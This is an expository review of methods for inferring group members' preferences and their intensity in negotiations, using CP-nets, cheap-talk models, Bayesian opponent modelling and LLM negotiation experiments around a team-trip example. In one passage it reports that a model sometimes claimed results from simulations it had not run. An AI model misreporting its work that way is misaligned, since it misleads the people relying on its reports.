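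An assistant that represents one participant knows that person's priorities, which can distort its view of everyone else's. In *Mind or Message?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), pairs of language-model agents negotiated over five issues with hidden weights. A model that read each transcript correctly named the partner's top priority 51.2 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

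The researchers then gave the same transcripts to a model acting as an outside analyst with its own stake. The analyst was right 66.6 per cent of the time when its priorities matched the negotiator's and 51.6 per cent when they were the opposite. The transcripts were the same in both cases, so the analyst must have been filling gaps in the evidence with its own preferences. An assistant working for Ana could likewise take Dev's "fine" to mean that he shares her love of the coast. A neutral mediator might avoid this, but the experiment cannot show whether it would, because every reader in it had a stake.

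Tone had a smaller effect. Li and colleagues rewrote the partner's messages to sound either assertive or accommodating and left the offers unchanged. The model found the top priority in 52.5 per cent of the assertive versions and 47.2 per cent of the accommodating ones. Each negotiation also included one issue on which both sides wanted the same outcome, but the model recognised it only 36.9 per cent of the time. A mediator with this weakness could waste a group's time seeking a compromise on an issue where everyone already agrees.

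Inferring a counterpart's preferences more accurately does not guarantee a better deal. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026), a small model inferred its counterpart's preferences with an accuracy of 0.62, and training raised this to between 0.63 and 0.71. The trained models' accuracy had little relation to how well they negotiated. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) likewise reports that simulated buyers and sellers often knew what the other side wanted but made little use of that knowledge.

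### Treating a turn as a commitment

A simple ranking can't express a preference that depends on something else, such as wanting the coast only in summer, but an older approach that uses explicit rules instead of a trained model can. In *Commitments to Preferences in Dialogue* (2011), Cadilhac, Asher and colleagues treat each turn in a conversation as committing its speaker to certain preferences. They developed their rules from 20 conversations in which two people arrange a meeting, then compared the results with untrained readers' judgements of three new conversations.

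Under this approach, the meaning of a turn depends on how it relates to earlier ones. Someone who accepts a proposal is treated as sharing the preference behind it, but only while any condition they attached holds. Ben's "Works for me, if we keep the 12th" commits him to paying about 200 euros for a trip on 12 June, but doesn't show what he would pay on another date.

Commitments are public and need not be sincere. Dev's "fine" commits him to 12 June, although he would much rather travel a week later. The others can hold him to that date, which is useful to record in the minutes of a meeting, but they can infer little from it about what he wants.

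In *Grounding Strategic Conversation* (2013), Cadilhac, Asher and colleagues applied the idea to chat among people playing *The Settlers of Catan*, a board game in which several players trade resources such as wood and sheep, but only one can win. Their program partly inferred each player's preferences from the chat, updated them as the players talked, and used game theory to predict which trades they would make. The researchers compared it with four simpler methods and found that it had to both track preferences and use game theory to succeed.

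This is useful evidence because the chat came from real people in a group, but the test scored predicted trades, not the preferences themselves. Trading talk is also unusually explicit. A player who offers wood for sheep states both what they want and what they will give up. When Ana writes that she would love the coast, she doesn't say what she would give up for it.

### A CP-net for the trip

Cadilhac, Asher and colleagues record conditional preferences in a CP-net (conditional preference network), a format that Boutilier and colleagues set out in *CP-nets* (2004). A CP-net is a graph with one node for each issue. An arrow from one issue to another means that the preference on the second depends on the choice made on the first. Each node has a table of preferences between outcomes that differ only on that issue.

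Suppose the team were choosing between June and November. Ana wrote that June would be best, that in November she would rather be in the hills than on a cold beach, and that cheaper is better either way. Together with her earlier wish for the coast in June, these preferences give a net with three nodes (date, place and price) and one arrow, from date to place.

| Issue | Depends on | Ana's preference, other things equal |
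|---|---|---|
| Date | Nothing | June over November |
| Place | Date | In June, the coast over the hills; in November, the hills over the coast |
| Cost | Nothing | 220 euros over 300 euros |

A system can compare two trips by changing one issue at a time. With the cost fixed at 220 euros, Ana ranks the coast in June first, followed by the hills in June, the hills in November, and the coast in November. Her best outcome is the coast in June for 220 euros, and her worst is the coast in November for 300.

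The net cannot rank the coast in June for 300 euros against the hills in June for 220. The first trip is better on place and the second on cost, and nothing Ana wrote shows which difference matters more to her. An additive utility function could rank them, but it would need weights that her messages don't provide. Leaving the pair unranked is more faithful to what she said, but it is little help to a group choosing between those two trips.

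A CP-net does imply one kind of priority, because an issue counts for more than the issues that depend on it. Ana's net ranks the hills in June above the hills in November, even though the hills are her second choice in June and her first in November. This follows only if her remark about June applies to both places. If she was thinking only of the coast, the net would give the date more importance than she intended.

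### From two people to four

With good reason, Cui and Lin warn that their results may not transfer to negotiations with more than two parties, and Li and colleagues make no claims about groups larger than two.

With two people and a fixed supply, one person's demand determines what is left for the other. If one camper asks for only the three packages of water, the other gets the remaining six packages. With four campers, the other three can divide those six packages in 100 ways. The demand reveals as much as before about the person who made it, but much less about what any one of the others could get.

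Everyone on a team trip gets the same date and place, so counting what people claim for themselves, which worked for the second camper, can't work for those two issues. Ana's proposal of 12 June, the coast and 220 euros applies equally to all four colleagues. The only clue to what she gave up is the more expensive house she had suggested earlier. She dropped it after Chloe objected to the price, which shows that Ana was willing to accommodate Chloe but gives no information about Ben or Dev.

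Each person also says less in a group. A CaSiNo conversation has about six messages per person, and the same conversation spread evenly over four people would have about three. There is also more to infer, since four people who each rank three issues can have 1,296 combinations of rankings, compared with 36 for two people. The early-message scores in the table above are therefore a better guide to how well a system would do on group conversations than the scores after five messages, and they may still be too high.

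Disagreement helps reveal the priorities of only the people who voice it. If people state their preferences because they are competing, an argument between Ana and Chloe about the price will reveal more about the two of them, but not about Ben and Dev, who are only watching. *MIND* (2026) simulates groups planning a trip. Each agent judges how much the current proposer cares from words such as "must" or "nice to have", so this method also reveals nothing about a person who makes no proposals.

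The trip chat doesn't show which issue comes second, even for Ana, Ben and Chloe, whose top priorities a reader could guess. Each of them actually gives equal weight to the other two issues, so a method that must produce a complete order would rank those two arbitrarily.

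## Estimating how strongly each participant cares

A list of priorities ranks one person's issues, but a group choosing between two options also needs to know how strongly each person prefers one to the other. Three of the four colleagues prefer 12 June to 19 June, so a vote would choose the 12th. Moving to the 19th would leave those three worse off by only 0.14 in total and Dev better off by 0.60. The vote would have the same result if Dev's gain were 0.01, because it counts only which date each person prefers.

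### Order, intensity and stake

Researchers who study voting call the resulting loss distortion. Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues (2021), in *Distortion in Social Choice Problems*, define it as the worst-case ratio of the highest total utility any option could give to the total utility of the option the voting rule picks. In their simplest example, half the voters prefer option a to option b and half prefer b to a. The rankings are tied, so suppose the rule picks a. The supporters of a may hardly care, valuing both options at about 0.5, while the supporters of b value b at 1 and a at 0. Option b would then have given three times the total utility of a.

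The loss can be much larger if people's scales differ. *Distortion Under Public-Spirited Voting* (2023) gives an example in which supporters of option *a* get a utility of 1 from their option and supporters of option *b* get 100 from theirs, so a victory for *a* is a hundred times worse than a victory for *b*. *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* (2022) concludes that, without some restriction on the scales, rankings give no significant information about total utility.

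The usual restriction is to give everyone the same scale, as the additive formula does, although this hides differences in stake. Suppose Ana and Dev both gave the date a weight of 0.6 but wanted opposite weekends, Ana because of a tennis match and Dev because of a family holiday he had already paid for. Each would lose 0.6 if the other's weekend won, although only Dev would lose a holiday. To record the difference, a system needs another number for each participant:

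**group value of a deal = sum over participants of (stake × utility)**

If Dev's stake is five times Ana's, his loss counts as 3.0 and hers as 0.6.

There are still good reasons to use equal scales. Aziz (2019), in *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities*, compares them to giving each person one vote. They also limit how much a participant can gain by exaggerating. Without them, if a system maximised total reported utility, a participant could get everything by reporting the highest utility for every item.

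### What people say and what they give up

The wording of a message is the most obvious evidence of how strongly someone cares. "Must" and "can't" suggest a strong preference, "prefer" a weaker one, and a hedge such as "maybe" or "if it's easy" a weaker one still. Repetition can also be a sign of a strong preference, but not every strong preference is repeated. Ana keeps returning to the coast, which she prefers to the hills by 0.6, but Dev never mentions his equally strong preference for 19 June.

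Wording also depends on the speaker. One person may say "a bit awkward" where another would say "impossible", and politeness can make a firm limit sound like a request, as in Chloe's "Can we stay near 200?" Comparing a message with the same person's usual style would help, but a system can't do that for someone who has written only one word.

A trade, in which someone gives up one thing to get another, is harder to fake. Suppose Dev offered to pay 300 euros instead of 220 if the group moved to 19 June. The offer would imply that

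**date weight × (value of 19 June − value of 12 June) ≥ cost weight × (value of 220 euros − value of 300 euros)**

For Dev this is 0.60 against 0.14, so he would gain from the trade. Ben has the same weights, but he would not pay the extra 80 euros to keep the 12th, because the difference between the weekends is worth only 0.06 to him. The offer shows that Dev cares more than Ben, which their priorities do not show, but it gives only a minimum for how much Dev cares.

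Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten (2024), in *Who cares?*, compared asking people how strongly they feel with forcing them to make trade-offs, in a survey of 3,551 US citizens. One group said how strongly they favoured or opposed ten policies. A second group did the same and also rated how important each policy was to them personally. The third group had 100 credits to spend on votes for or against the policies. The credits needed for each policy equalled the square of the number of votes, so three votes on one policy took nine credits and ten votes took all 100.

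The researchers then gave people chances to act on their opinions, for example by donating part of a possible $100 lottery prize to a campaign group. The votes predicted donations significantly better than the plain strength ratings. Adding the importance ratings brought no statistically clear improvement on any of the six measures of behaviour. Most people chose the strongest level of support for equal pay for women, so the votes separated them where the rating couldn't. The share of women rose steadily with the number of votes people bought in favour.

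Two people who each spend nine credits from their budgets on a policy may not care about it equally, as Cavaillé and colleagues acknowledge. Trades in money have the same weakness, since giving up 80 euros may be harder for Chloe than for a better-paid colleague. The final terms of a negotiation can also mislead. In the simulated bargaining in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, they depended heavily on the opening offers rather than the agents' actual weights, so a system that inferred intensity from those terms would partly be measuring who made a high opening offer.

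Another approach is to ask participants whether a preference is strong or weak. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) notes that people often find this easier than giving a number, and cites evidence that even a little information about intensity can improve a group's choice.

### Why people exaggerate, and what remains believable

Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender gives up nothing by sending it and the listener can't check it. Most statements about how much someone cares are cheap talk. Suppose Ben cares about an issue at 4 out of 10 but would like the group to act as if he cared at 5. If the others believed whatever number he gave, he would say 5. If they expected this and subtracted a point, he would say 6, and so on until the others could learn nothing from the exact number.

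Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that a speaker whose interests differ from the listener's can still convey some information. In their model, the speaker knows a fact and the listener chooses an action that affects them both. In equilibrium, where neither gains by behaving differently, the speaker reveals only a range that contains the truth. The closer their interests are, the more the speaker can reveal.

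In lecture notes titled *Cheap Talk*, Wolitzky (2024) works out the case where all values are equally likely and each side's loss grows with the square of the distance from its ideal. The boundaries between the ranges follow a simple rule:

**next boundary = 2 × current boundary − previous boundary + 4 × bias**

The bias is how far above the truth the speaker wants the listener to act. On a scale of intensity from 0 to 10, the rule gives these ranges at most:

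| Bias | Ranges the listener can believe |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 to 1.3, 1.3 to 4.7, 4.7 to 10 |
| 1 | 0 to 3, 3 to 10 |
| 2 | 0 to 1, 1 to 10 |
| 2.5 or more | None (the message reveals nothing) |

With a bias of 1, the listener treats a "weak" preference as 1.5 and a "strong" one as 6.5, the midpoints of the ranges 0 to 3 and 3 to 10. A speaker at exactly 3 would like to be treated as a 4, which is 2.5 away from both midpoints, so they gain nothing by lying. The lower range is always narrower, so a mediator learns more from "I don't mind" than from "I really need this".

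People can reveal more by comparing issues. *Cheap talk comparisons in multi-issue bargaining* (Chakraborty and Harbaugh, 2003) describes a country offering land in two border regions to a neighbour that privately knows which region it values more. If the neighbour can accept or reject each region separately, it has a reason to lie about which matters more. In the paper's worked example, the two countries agree on both regions 25 per cent of the time under this arrangement. If the offer is a single package, they agree about 61 per cent of the time without any communication, and over 70 per cent of the time when the neighbour first says which region it prefers. That statement is credible because exaggerating the value of one region means playing down the other.

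A mediator can therefore put more trust in "the date matters more to me than the price" than in "the date matters enormously", provided the group settles both issues in one package. In *Comparative cheap talk*, Chakraborty and Harbaugh (2007) add that such comparisons can lose credibility when the listener already knows that the speaker has much more to gain on one issue than on another. A comparison also shows only which issue matters more to that person, not how strongly they feel compared with anyone else.

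These models assume that speakers exaggerate whenever it benefits them, which is too harsh a view of most colleagues. Konishi et al., whose method treats statements as sincere, suggest that a later version could give statements less weight when they don't match the speaker's offers.

### How MIND turns wording into a number

*MIND*, the simulation of groups planning a trip, estimates intensity from wording and then acts on the estimate. Groups of two to four agents, all played by GPT-4.1-mini, settle one item at a time, such as the price range of restaurants. Each agent has a preferred value for each item and a private intensity from 1 to 10, which it must not state. The procedure has five steps:

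1. One agent proposes a value, in a tone that depends on its intensity. The instructions ask for strict and urgent wording at 9–10, firm wording at 7–8, warm and polite wording at 4–6, and brief, indifferent wording at 1–3.
2. Every other agent guesses the proposer's intensity. Its prompt links words like "must" and "essential" to 9–10, and "prefer" and "nice to have" to 1–4.
3. The agent compares the guess with its own intensity. It accepts if the proposal matches what it wants, yields if the proposer seems to care more, looks for a compromise if the two are similar, and pushes for its own value if it cares much more.
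4. It votes accordingly. Yielding means agreeing, while compromising or pushing means disagreeing and naming another value.
5. If most of the group disagrees, the proposer usually has to revise the proposal. After three rounds without a majority, the group adopts the choice of the agent with the highest intensity.

The researchers used 201 negotiation cases to compare this with a version in which the agents did not adjust their tone or estimate one another's intensity.

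| Result | Without tone and estimates | MIND |
|---|---|---|
| Items settled without the final tie-break | 82.7% | 93.2% |
| Voluntary agreements in which the choice of an agent with the highest intensity won | 26.5% | 34.7% |
| Agents' original preferences that survived | 25.8% | 23.9% |
| Total satisfaction, weighted by intensity | 18.0 | 20.0 |

Slightly fewer of the original preferences survived, but those that did mattered more to the agents who held them. A system that trades by intensity should have this effect. The instructions also contributed, because they told agents with mild preferences to yield to anyone who sounded strict or firm.

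Across 359 guesses on a ten-point scale, the agents' average error was 1.27 points. 67.7 per cent of the guesses were within one point of the true intensity, and 90.2 per cent were within two. The correlation between guessed and true intensity was 0.69, so the guesses did track how strongly participants cared. But two points either way covers half the scale, and the paper gives no score for guessing the same number every time. The researchers built the groups around conflicts with intensities from 6 to 8, and a constant guess of 7 would be within one point for all of those.

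An error of two points can also change a decision. In one published example, two agents guessed 7 for a proposer whose intensity was 5. An agent with an intensity of 6 who made the same mistake would yield to someone who cared less.

The task was much easier than interpreting real conversation because the speakers chose their words to match an intensity band, the listeners had instructions for decoding some of those words, and the same model played both roles. A listener who always recognised the right band and guessed its middle would never be off by more than one point. Almost a third of the guesses were off by more than that, so the agents lost information even with a shared way of linking words to intensity.

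Real colleagues share no such code, and GPT-5 did poorly at judging how agreeably people responded to one another in Lim and colleagues' restaurant chats. It is also unclear whether agents prompted to show emotion do so as people would, a question *Deal Me Maybe* (2026) raises about automated buyers and sellers. The campsite negotiations were between real people, but they can't be used to test estimates of who cares more, because the researchers gave every participant the same set of point values, so nobody had more at stake than anyone else.

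Under MIND's code, Dev's "fine" would sound like an intensity of 1 to 3. Applying the procedure to people would also invite exaggeration, because it settles each item separately and rewards whoever sounds most urgent. MIND's agents do not exploit this because their instructions tie their tone to their true intensity.

### Comparing one person with another

Even an exact measure of how much each participant cares about an issue relative to their other preferences would not show whether Dev cares more than Ana. Welfare economists, who study how to judge outcomes for a group, have long disagreed about whether such comparisons are possible.

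The economist Lionel Robbins doubted that interpersonal comparisons of utility could be scientific, because nobody can observe another person's satisfaction. In a comment from 1938, reprinted as *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1997), he treated them as closer to value judgements than to verifiable facts. He did not object to people making them openly, and he said the dispute had only slight practical implications. According to *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, an introductory essay, most economists accept his position.

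A mediator that follows Robbins can't present 19 June as better for the group just because Dev gains more than the others lose. It can still recommend a change that leaves nobody worse off. Suppose the group moves to 19 June and splits the same 880 euros differently. Suppose also that the value of money changes evenly between the prices in the original table.

| | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Dev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
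| 12 June: price in euros | 220 | 220 | 220 | 220 |
| 12 June: utility | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.34 |
| 19 June: price in euros | 190 | 180 | 210 | 300 |
| 19 June: utility | 0.945 | 0.74 | 0.825 | 0.80 |

Ben is as well off as before and everyone else is better off, so the mediator doesn't need to compare one person's feelings with another's. Dev might still resent paying 80 euros more to be at his daughter's birthday, and the calculation doesn't show whether he should have to.

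In *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Harsanyi (2008) replies that people make such comparisons all the time, for example when deciding which friend would most enjoy a spare concert ticket. He reasons that a person's utility depends on their situation and on their psychological characteristics, such as tastes formed by upbringing and experience. If the same psychological laws apply to everyone, an observer who knew those laws and characteristics could work out anyone's utility. Real observers know them only roughly and will make mistakes, especially about people from very different cultures, but these mistakes don't make the comparisons meaningless.

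On Harsanyi's view, a mediator may conclude that Dev probably has more to lose than Ana, as long as it treats this as an estimate and can give reasons, such as a prepaid holiday. He also distinguishes comparing differences in utility, which is needed to add up gains and losses, from comparing levels, which is needed to help the worst-off person. On the trip's equal scales, 19 June at 220 euros each does better on both total utility and the utility of the worst-off person. The total rises from 2.84 to 3.30, and the lowest utility rises from Dev's 0.34 to Ben's 0.68.

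Harsanyi's method is weakest in how the observer gets the estimate. It relies on empathy, which Gandjour (2024) explains in *Perspectives on interpersonal utility comparisons* as imagining living the other person's life and taking over that person's preferences completely. Adler considers this reliance problematic in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons*. Language models may also fail to take over another person's preferences, since the analysts in Li and colleagues' experiment filled gaps in the evidence with their own priorities.

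Pivato (2010), in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, takes a middle position, in which some comparisons between people are possible and others remain undecided. A mediator can apply this idea by checking how far off its assumption about scales would have to be to change the answer. At 220 euros each, 19 June gives the higher total unless Dev's scale is given less than 23 per cent of the weight of each other person's (0.14 ÷ 0.60). A mediator that is unsure of Dev's exact stake, but confident that it is at least a quarter of anyone else's, can therefore recommend 19 June.

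Another method avoids the comparison by multiplying gains instead of adding them. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021) sets out this method, the Nash product, for two parties. Each person's gain is the amount by which their utility exceeds what they would get without a deal. Extending the method to the four colleagues at 220 euros each, with their reservation values as the no-deal utilities, gives 0.0036 for 12 June and 0.0409 for 19 June. Multiplying Dev's scale by ten would make both figures ten times larger, so 19 June would still be chosen. For the same reason, the product can't reflect differences in stake, and Dev's lost holiday would count no more than Ana's missed tennis match.

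## Updating an estimate as offers and statements arrive

Evidence about each person arrives gradually in a conversation, so a system has to keep revising its estimates. The standard method is Bayesian opponent modelling. The system assigns a probability to each of several candidate profiles, which are sets of preferences that a participant might have. After each turn, it multiplies each profile's probability by how likely that turn would have been if the profile were correct, then rescales the results to add up to 1. "Opponent" is the usual word in research on bargaining software, although Baarslag, Hendrikx and colleagues (2015), in *Learning about the opponent in automated bilateral negotiation*, point out that both sides can benefit from such a model.

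### Learning from offers

In *Opponent Modelling in Automated Multi-Issue Negotiation Using Bayesian Learning*, Hindriks and Tykhonov (2008) developed a version for two programs that exchange offers. Each candidate profile is an additive utility function like those of the four colleagues. To keep the list short, they consider only the possible rankings of the issues and calculate weights from the ranks. With three issues, the weights are always 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17 in some order. Option values can rise steadily, fall steadily, or rise to a peak and then fall.

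An offer is useful evidence only if the system has some idea of how good it is for the sender. Hindriks and Tykhonov assume that negotiators begin with the deal they like best and then concede at a steady rate:

**target utility = 1 − 0.05 × round number**

In round 3, the target is 0.85. A profile fits the offer well if it gives the offer a utility close to the target, and a bell curve measures the fit (∝ means "is proportional to"):

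**likelihood of the offer ∝ exp(−(utility under the profile − target)² / (2 × spread²))**

The spread encodes how closely the sender is assumed to follow the expected pattern. A small spread makes the system learn faster, but Hindriks and Tykhonov warn that too small a spread can lead to wrong conclusions.

Under this model, an opening offer shows which options the sender likes but not which issues matter most. The sender's favourite deal has a utility of 1 whatever the weights are, so every ranking of the issues fits the offer equally well. Later offers reveal priorities because they show which issues the sender has conceded on.

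In one test with four issues, a dealer that learned from a buyer's offers got a utility of 0.83, and the buyer got 0.76. With a dealer that considered only its own preferences, the dealer got 0.64 and the buyer got 0.56. These tests measured the quality of the deals, not the accuracy of the learned profiles.

Baarslag and colleagues note that programs may exchange thousands of offers in under a minute, while people may exchange as few as ten and make up for it by talking about what they want. In the trip chat, only Ana's message in turn 9 proposes a date, a place and a cost together, so a system that learned only from complete offers would learn nothing about the other three participants.

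### Adding what people say

Konishi and colleagues extended the method to cover statements as well as offers. Their system handles each turn in three steps:

1. A language model reduces the statement to a target and a stance. The target is an issue, an option, or a comparison between two issues or two options. The stance is "prefer" or "oppose".
2. Luce's choice rule, named after the psychologist R. Duncan Luce, turns this into a probability for each profile. The rule makes the chance of choosing something proportional to its value. The probability that a person will single out an issue as important is therefore that issue's weight divided by the sum of all the weights.
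3. The system multiplies the likelihoods of the statement and the offer and updates every profile:

**new probability ∝ old probability × likelihood of the statement × likelihood of the offer**

Suppose the system compares just two profiles for Ben, which start out equally likely. He writes, "The date matters most." Then, in round 3, he proposes a deal whose date and cost are ideal for him (both worth 1) but whose place is worth 0.25. The spread is 0.15.

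| | Date-first profile | Place-first profile |
|---|---|---|
| Weights for date, place, cost | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 |
| Starting probability | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Likelihood of the statement | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Probability after the statement | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Utility of the offer | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| Likelihood of the offer | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| Probability after the offer | 0.96 | 0.04 |

The statement is three times as likely under the date-first profile, which raises that profile's probability from 0.50 to 0.75. The offer matches the target of 0.85 exactly under that profile and misses it by 0.30 under the other, so the probability rises to about 0.96. A statement that cost matters most would have left the probability unchanged, because both profiles give cost the same weight.

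The relative weight of words and offers depends heavily on the spread, which Konishi and colleagues set to 1.0. On the 0-to-1 utility scale used here, that spread would let Ben's offer move the estimate only from 0.75 to 0.76, so the estimate would depend almost entirely on his words.

Luce's rule also treats a clear statement as fairly weak evidence, because it implies that someone with a weight of 0.6 for the date would name the date only 60 per cent of the time. It doesn't account for what prompted the remark, so an answer to Ana's question about the place would count as much as a comment Ben volunteered. The signal also leaves out intensity, so "I must have the 12th" and "I'd prefer the 12th" produce the same update because they have the same target and stance.

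### A negotiation game with six parties

Konishi and colleagues tested their method on the sports-facility negotiation, a game from Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2023). *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, their paper, adapted the game from a classroom exercise. The six parties include the company that wants to build the facility, the government department that would help pay for it, an environmental group and a labour union. They negotiate five issues, such as the ecological impact and the hiring rules, each with three to five options.

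Each party has secret scores for the options and a secret minimum for the whole deal. Each party's best possible deal is worth 100 points to it. For 24 rounds, the parties take turns commenting and proposing deals, and then the company makes a final proposal. A deal passes if it meets the minimum of at least five parties, including the company and the department, which both have a veto.

In the original experiments, GPT-4 agents reached a passing deal in 81 per cent of games and satisfied all six parties in 33 per cent. When the prompt no longer told them to infer the others' preferences, these rates fell to 60 and 15 per cent. Each rate came from only 20 games, but the drop suggests that thinking about the other parties helped.

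Konishi and colleagues used stricter minimums and ran each method 500 times with GPT-4.1. They compared their method with one that learned only from offers, one in which the language model guessed the other parties' scores directly, and one with no separate estimation step.

| Method | All six satisfied | At least five satisfied | All six satisfied when only the company estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
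| Offers and statements | 0.62 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| Offers only | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.45 |
| Direct guessing | 0.32 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| No estimation | 0.37 | 0.76 | – |

Except in the last row, the first two columns show the results when every party estimated the others' preferences. Using both kinds of evidence gave the highest rate of full agreement, but learning from offers alone satisfied at least five parties slightly more often. With 500 runs, each rate has a standard error of up to about 0.02, so the difference between 0.62 and 0.56 is borderline, and the one between 0.92 and 0.89 could easily be chance. When only the company made estimates, adding statements barely helped.

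### How accurate the estimates were

The researchers also compared the company's estimates of the other parties' scores with the true scores. They used the mean squared error, which averages the squares of the mistakes, so large mistakes count heavily and lower is better. The last column below shows the error if the company had guessed 10 points for every option, calculated from the published scores with all 19 options counted equally. Ten is a natural guess for someone who knows nothing about a party, because if a perfect deal is worth 100 points over five issues, the best option on an issue is worth 20 on average and a middling one about 10.

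| Party | Offers and statements | Offers only | Direct guessing | 10 points for everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayor | 159 | 112 | 167 | 125 |
| Other cities | 217 | 232 | 238 | 262 |
| Labour union | 120 | 155 | 185 | 175 |
| Department of Tourism | 99 | 120 | 96 | 115 |
| Environmental League | 201 | 324 | 129 | 269 |
| Average | 159 | 189 | 163 | 189 |

The combined method had the lowest average error, but only slightly lower than direct guessing. Direct guessing was slightly more accurate for the Department of Tourism and much more accurate for the Environmental League, while estimates from offers alone were most accurate for the mayor.

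On average, learning from offers was no more accurate than guessing 10 points for everything, yet groups that used it reached full agreement far more often than groups with no estimation. Direct guessing was nearly as accurate as the combined method but led to the fewest agreements, so lower error in points did not reliably lead to more agreement. Konishi and colleagues suggest that their method helped because its accuracy was more even across the parties. That doesn't explain why learning from offers led to the second-most agreements, since its errors were the most uneven of all. Finding an acceptable deal may depend more on knowing which way a party leans on each issue than on estimating its scores accurately.

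Some preferences in this game are also easy to guess without any conversation. Abdelnabi and colleagues asked GPT-4 agents to name the others' preferred options before the talks began, and the agents were right 61 per cent of the time. An environmental league obviously wants to protect the environment, which probably made direct guessing more accurate in that row of the table.

García, Hájková and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, took this further by letting the company choose a deal without hearing from anyone. With GPT-4o mini, the company found a passing deal in nine out of ten games, compared with eight out of ten after a full negotiation. They also point out that the other parties don't really vote, because the software accepts a deal for them whenever it meets their minimum. They conclude that the game does not measure communication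 or negotiation skill.

This criticism applies less to full agreement, which none of those GPT-4o mini games reached. In Konishi and colleagues' experiment, the rate of full agreement rose from 0.46 to 0.62 when the other five parties estimated preferences too. Only the company could make the final proposal, so the other parties' messages must have influenced what it proposed. Still, a system in the colleagues' chat would start with much less information, because their names and jobs don't indicate where they want to go in June.

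### Letting a language model do the calculation

Direct guessing might do better with a newer model that reasons at length before it answers, which GPT-4.1 does not do. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) gave models the results of experiments on fictional proteins, along with all the probabilities needed to work out which of eight types a protein belonged to. The models' answers soon differed widely from the correct probabilities when they did not reason, but newer models were almost exactly right with reasoning switched on.

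On a harder version that required simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified what it needed to do but sometimes reported results from simulations it had not run. When it could run Python code, it came close to the correct answer.

A language model may update its estimates less reliably as a conversation gets longer. According to *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), models playing simplified poker and other games updated their beliefs about an opponent in a roughly Bayesian way at first, but less so as play went on. Keeping the probabilities in a list outside the model would guard against this and let participants inspect them.

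Even with better arithmetic, the main difficulty is that nobody knows how likely Ben is to write "Works for me" under each possible set of preferences. Filbry and colleagues could tell the models exactly how likely each result was for each type of protein, but a system interpreting a conversation has to rely on assumptions about how people talk and bargain.

### Sincere statements and independent evidence

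The method treats statements as sincere, so it would move towards the wrong profile if Ben cared most about the place but said "the date matters most" so that he could later trade the date away. One simple precaution is to raise a statement's likelihoods to a power between 0 and 1. With a power of 0.5, Ben's statement would move the estimate from 0.50 to 0.63 instead of 0.75, so his offers could correct it more easily.

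Variants of the game could test this assumption. When Abdelnabi and colleagues told one party to be greedy, GPT-4's success rate fell from 81 to 57 per cent, or to 27 per cent when the greedy party was the company. Those figures show that selfish bargaining makes agreement harder, but they don't measure how much it would mislead a system that takes statements at face value.

The method also assumes that, for a given profile, the words and the offer are independent evidence. This is unlikely to hold because Konishi and colleagues prompted the language model to consider the offers as well as the words, and to include preferences that a party never mentioned. If the model inferred from Ben's offer that he cares about the date, and recorded this as a statement, the system would count the offer twice. The probability of the date-first profile would rise from 0.96 to about 0.99 with no new evidence.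 It would rise in the same way if Ben repeated himself.

The prompt also requires at least one signal from everyone in the chat, so the model would have to read a preference into Dev's "fine".

Successive messages aren't independent either. Cui and Lin tested turn-by-turn updating on the campsite negotiations between real people. A language model judged how well each new message fitted the six possible priority orders, and the system multiplied these judgements together. They measured the results with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. The best turn-by-turn version scored 0.176, worse than the 0.139 from giving all six orders the same probability, and its estimates got worse as more messages arrived.

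The score improved to 0.085 when the model judged the whole conversation instead of only the latest message. This makes sense because a message such as "Works for me" means little without the one before it. But a system that rereads the whole conversation at each turn should return to its starting probabilities each time, or it will count the early messages more than once.

### Assuming how people concede

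The interpretation of an offer depends on the assumed target. Suppose Ben concedes faster than predicted, and his real target in round 3 is 0.55. His offer is worth exactly 0.55 under the place-first profile, so it supports that profile. The probability that he puts the date first should then fall from 0.75 to 0.29, rather than rise to 0.96. If the system assigns equal probability to both targets, the offer doesn't favor either profile, and the estimate should stay at 0.75.

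Colleagues in a group chat have no reason to make concessions on a fixed schedule. Chloe's first request may already be close to her limit, while Ana drops the 300-euro house as soon as somebody objects. Assuming a schedule also means counting every less demanding offer as a concession, even when the person has changed their mind about what they want.

An offer also reflects what the sender thinks other people want. In the simulated car sales in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, telling only the seller about the buyer's preferences helped the buyer and hurt the seller, who often just accommodated the buyer. A system that assumed the seller was following a steady plan could mistake the buyer's preferences for the seller's own. The risk is greater in a group, where one proposal may accommodate several people.

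### A long list that can still miss the right profile

The number of candidate profiles grows very quickly with the number of issues. With *n* issues and *m* possible patterns of option values for each, the list has *n*! × *m*ⁿ profiles. The six-party game has 120 rankings and 720 combinations of patterns, or 86,400 profiles for each party. Ten issues with five patterns each would give about 35 trillion.

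Hindriks and Tykhonov deal with this by learning each weight and each pattern separately. With eleven possible weights and five patterns per issue, ten issues need only 160 probabilities. But each update relies on the current estimates of all the other weights and patterns, so an early mistake can affect the rest. In a ten-issue negotiation, this faster version stayed about as close to the best possible deals as an older strategy did. The full method had outperformed that older strategy on five issues.

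Even a very long list may not contain the right profile. In the six-party game, the Environmental League divides all its points between two of the five issues, so their combined weight is 1. If the weights come from ranks, as in Hindriks and Tykhonov's method, the top two issues can have a combined weight of at most 0.60. This may help explain why both Bayesian methods did so much worse than direct guessing for that party.

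For a small decision such as the team trip, the list of profiles can cover more sets of weights and still be short. Ranks and one pattern per option give only 108 profiles per colleague, but none has the correct weights, because the top issue always gets 0.50 instead of 0.6. Allowing every set of weights in steps of 0.2 would include the correct ones and increase the list to just 378.
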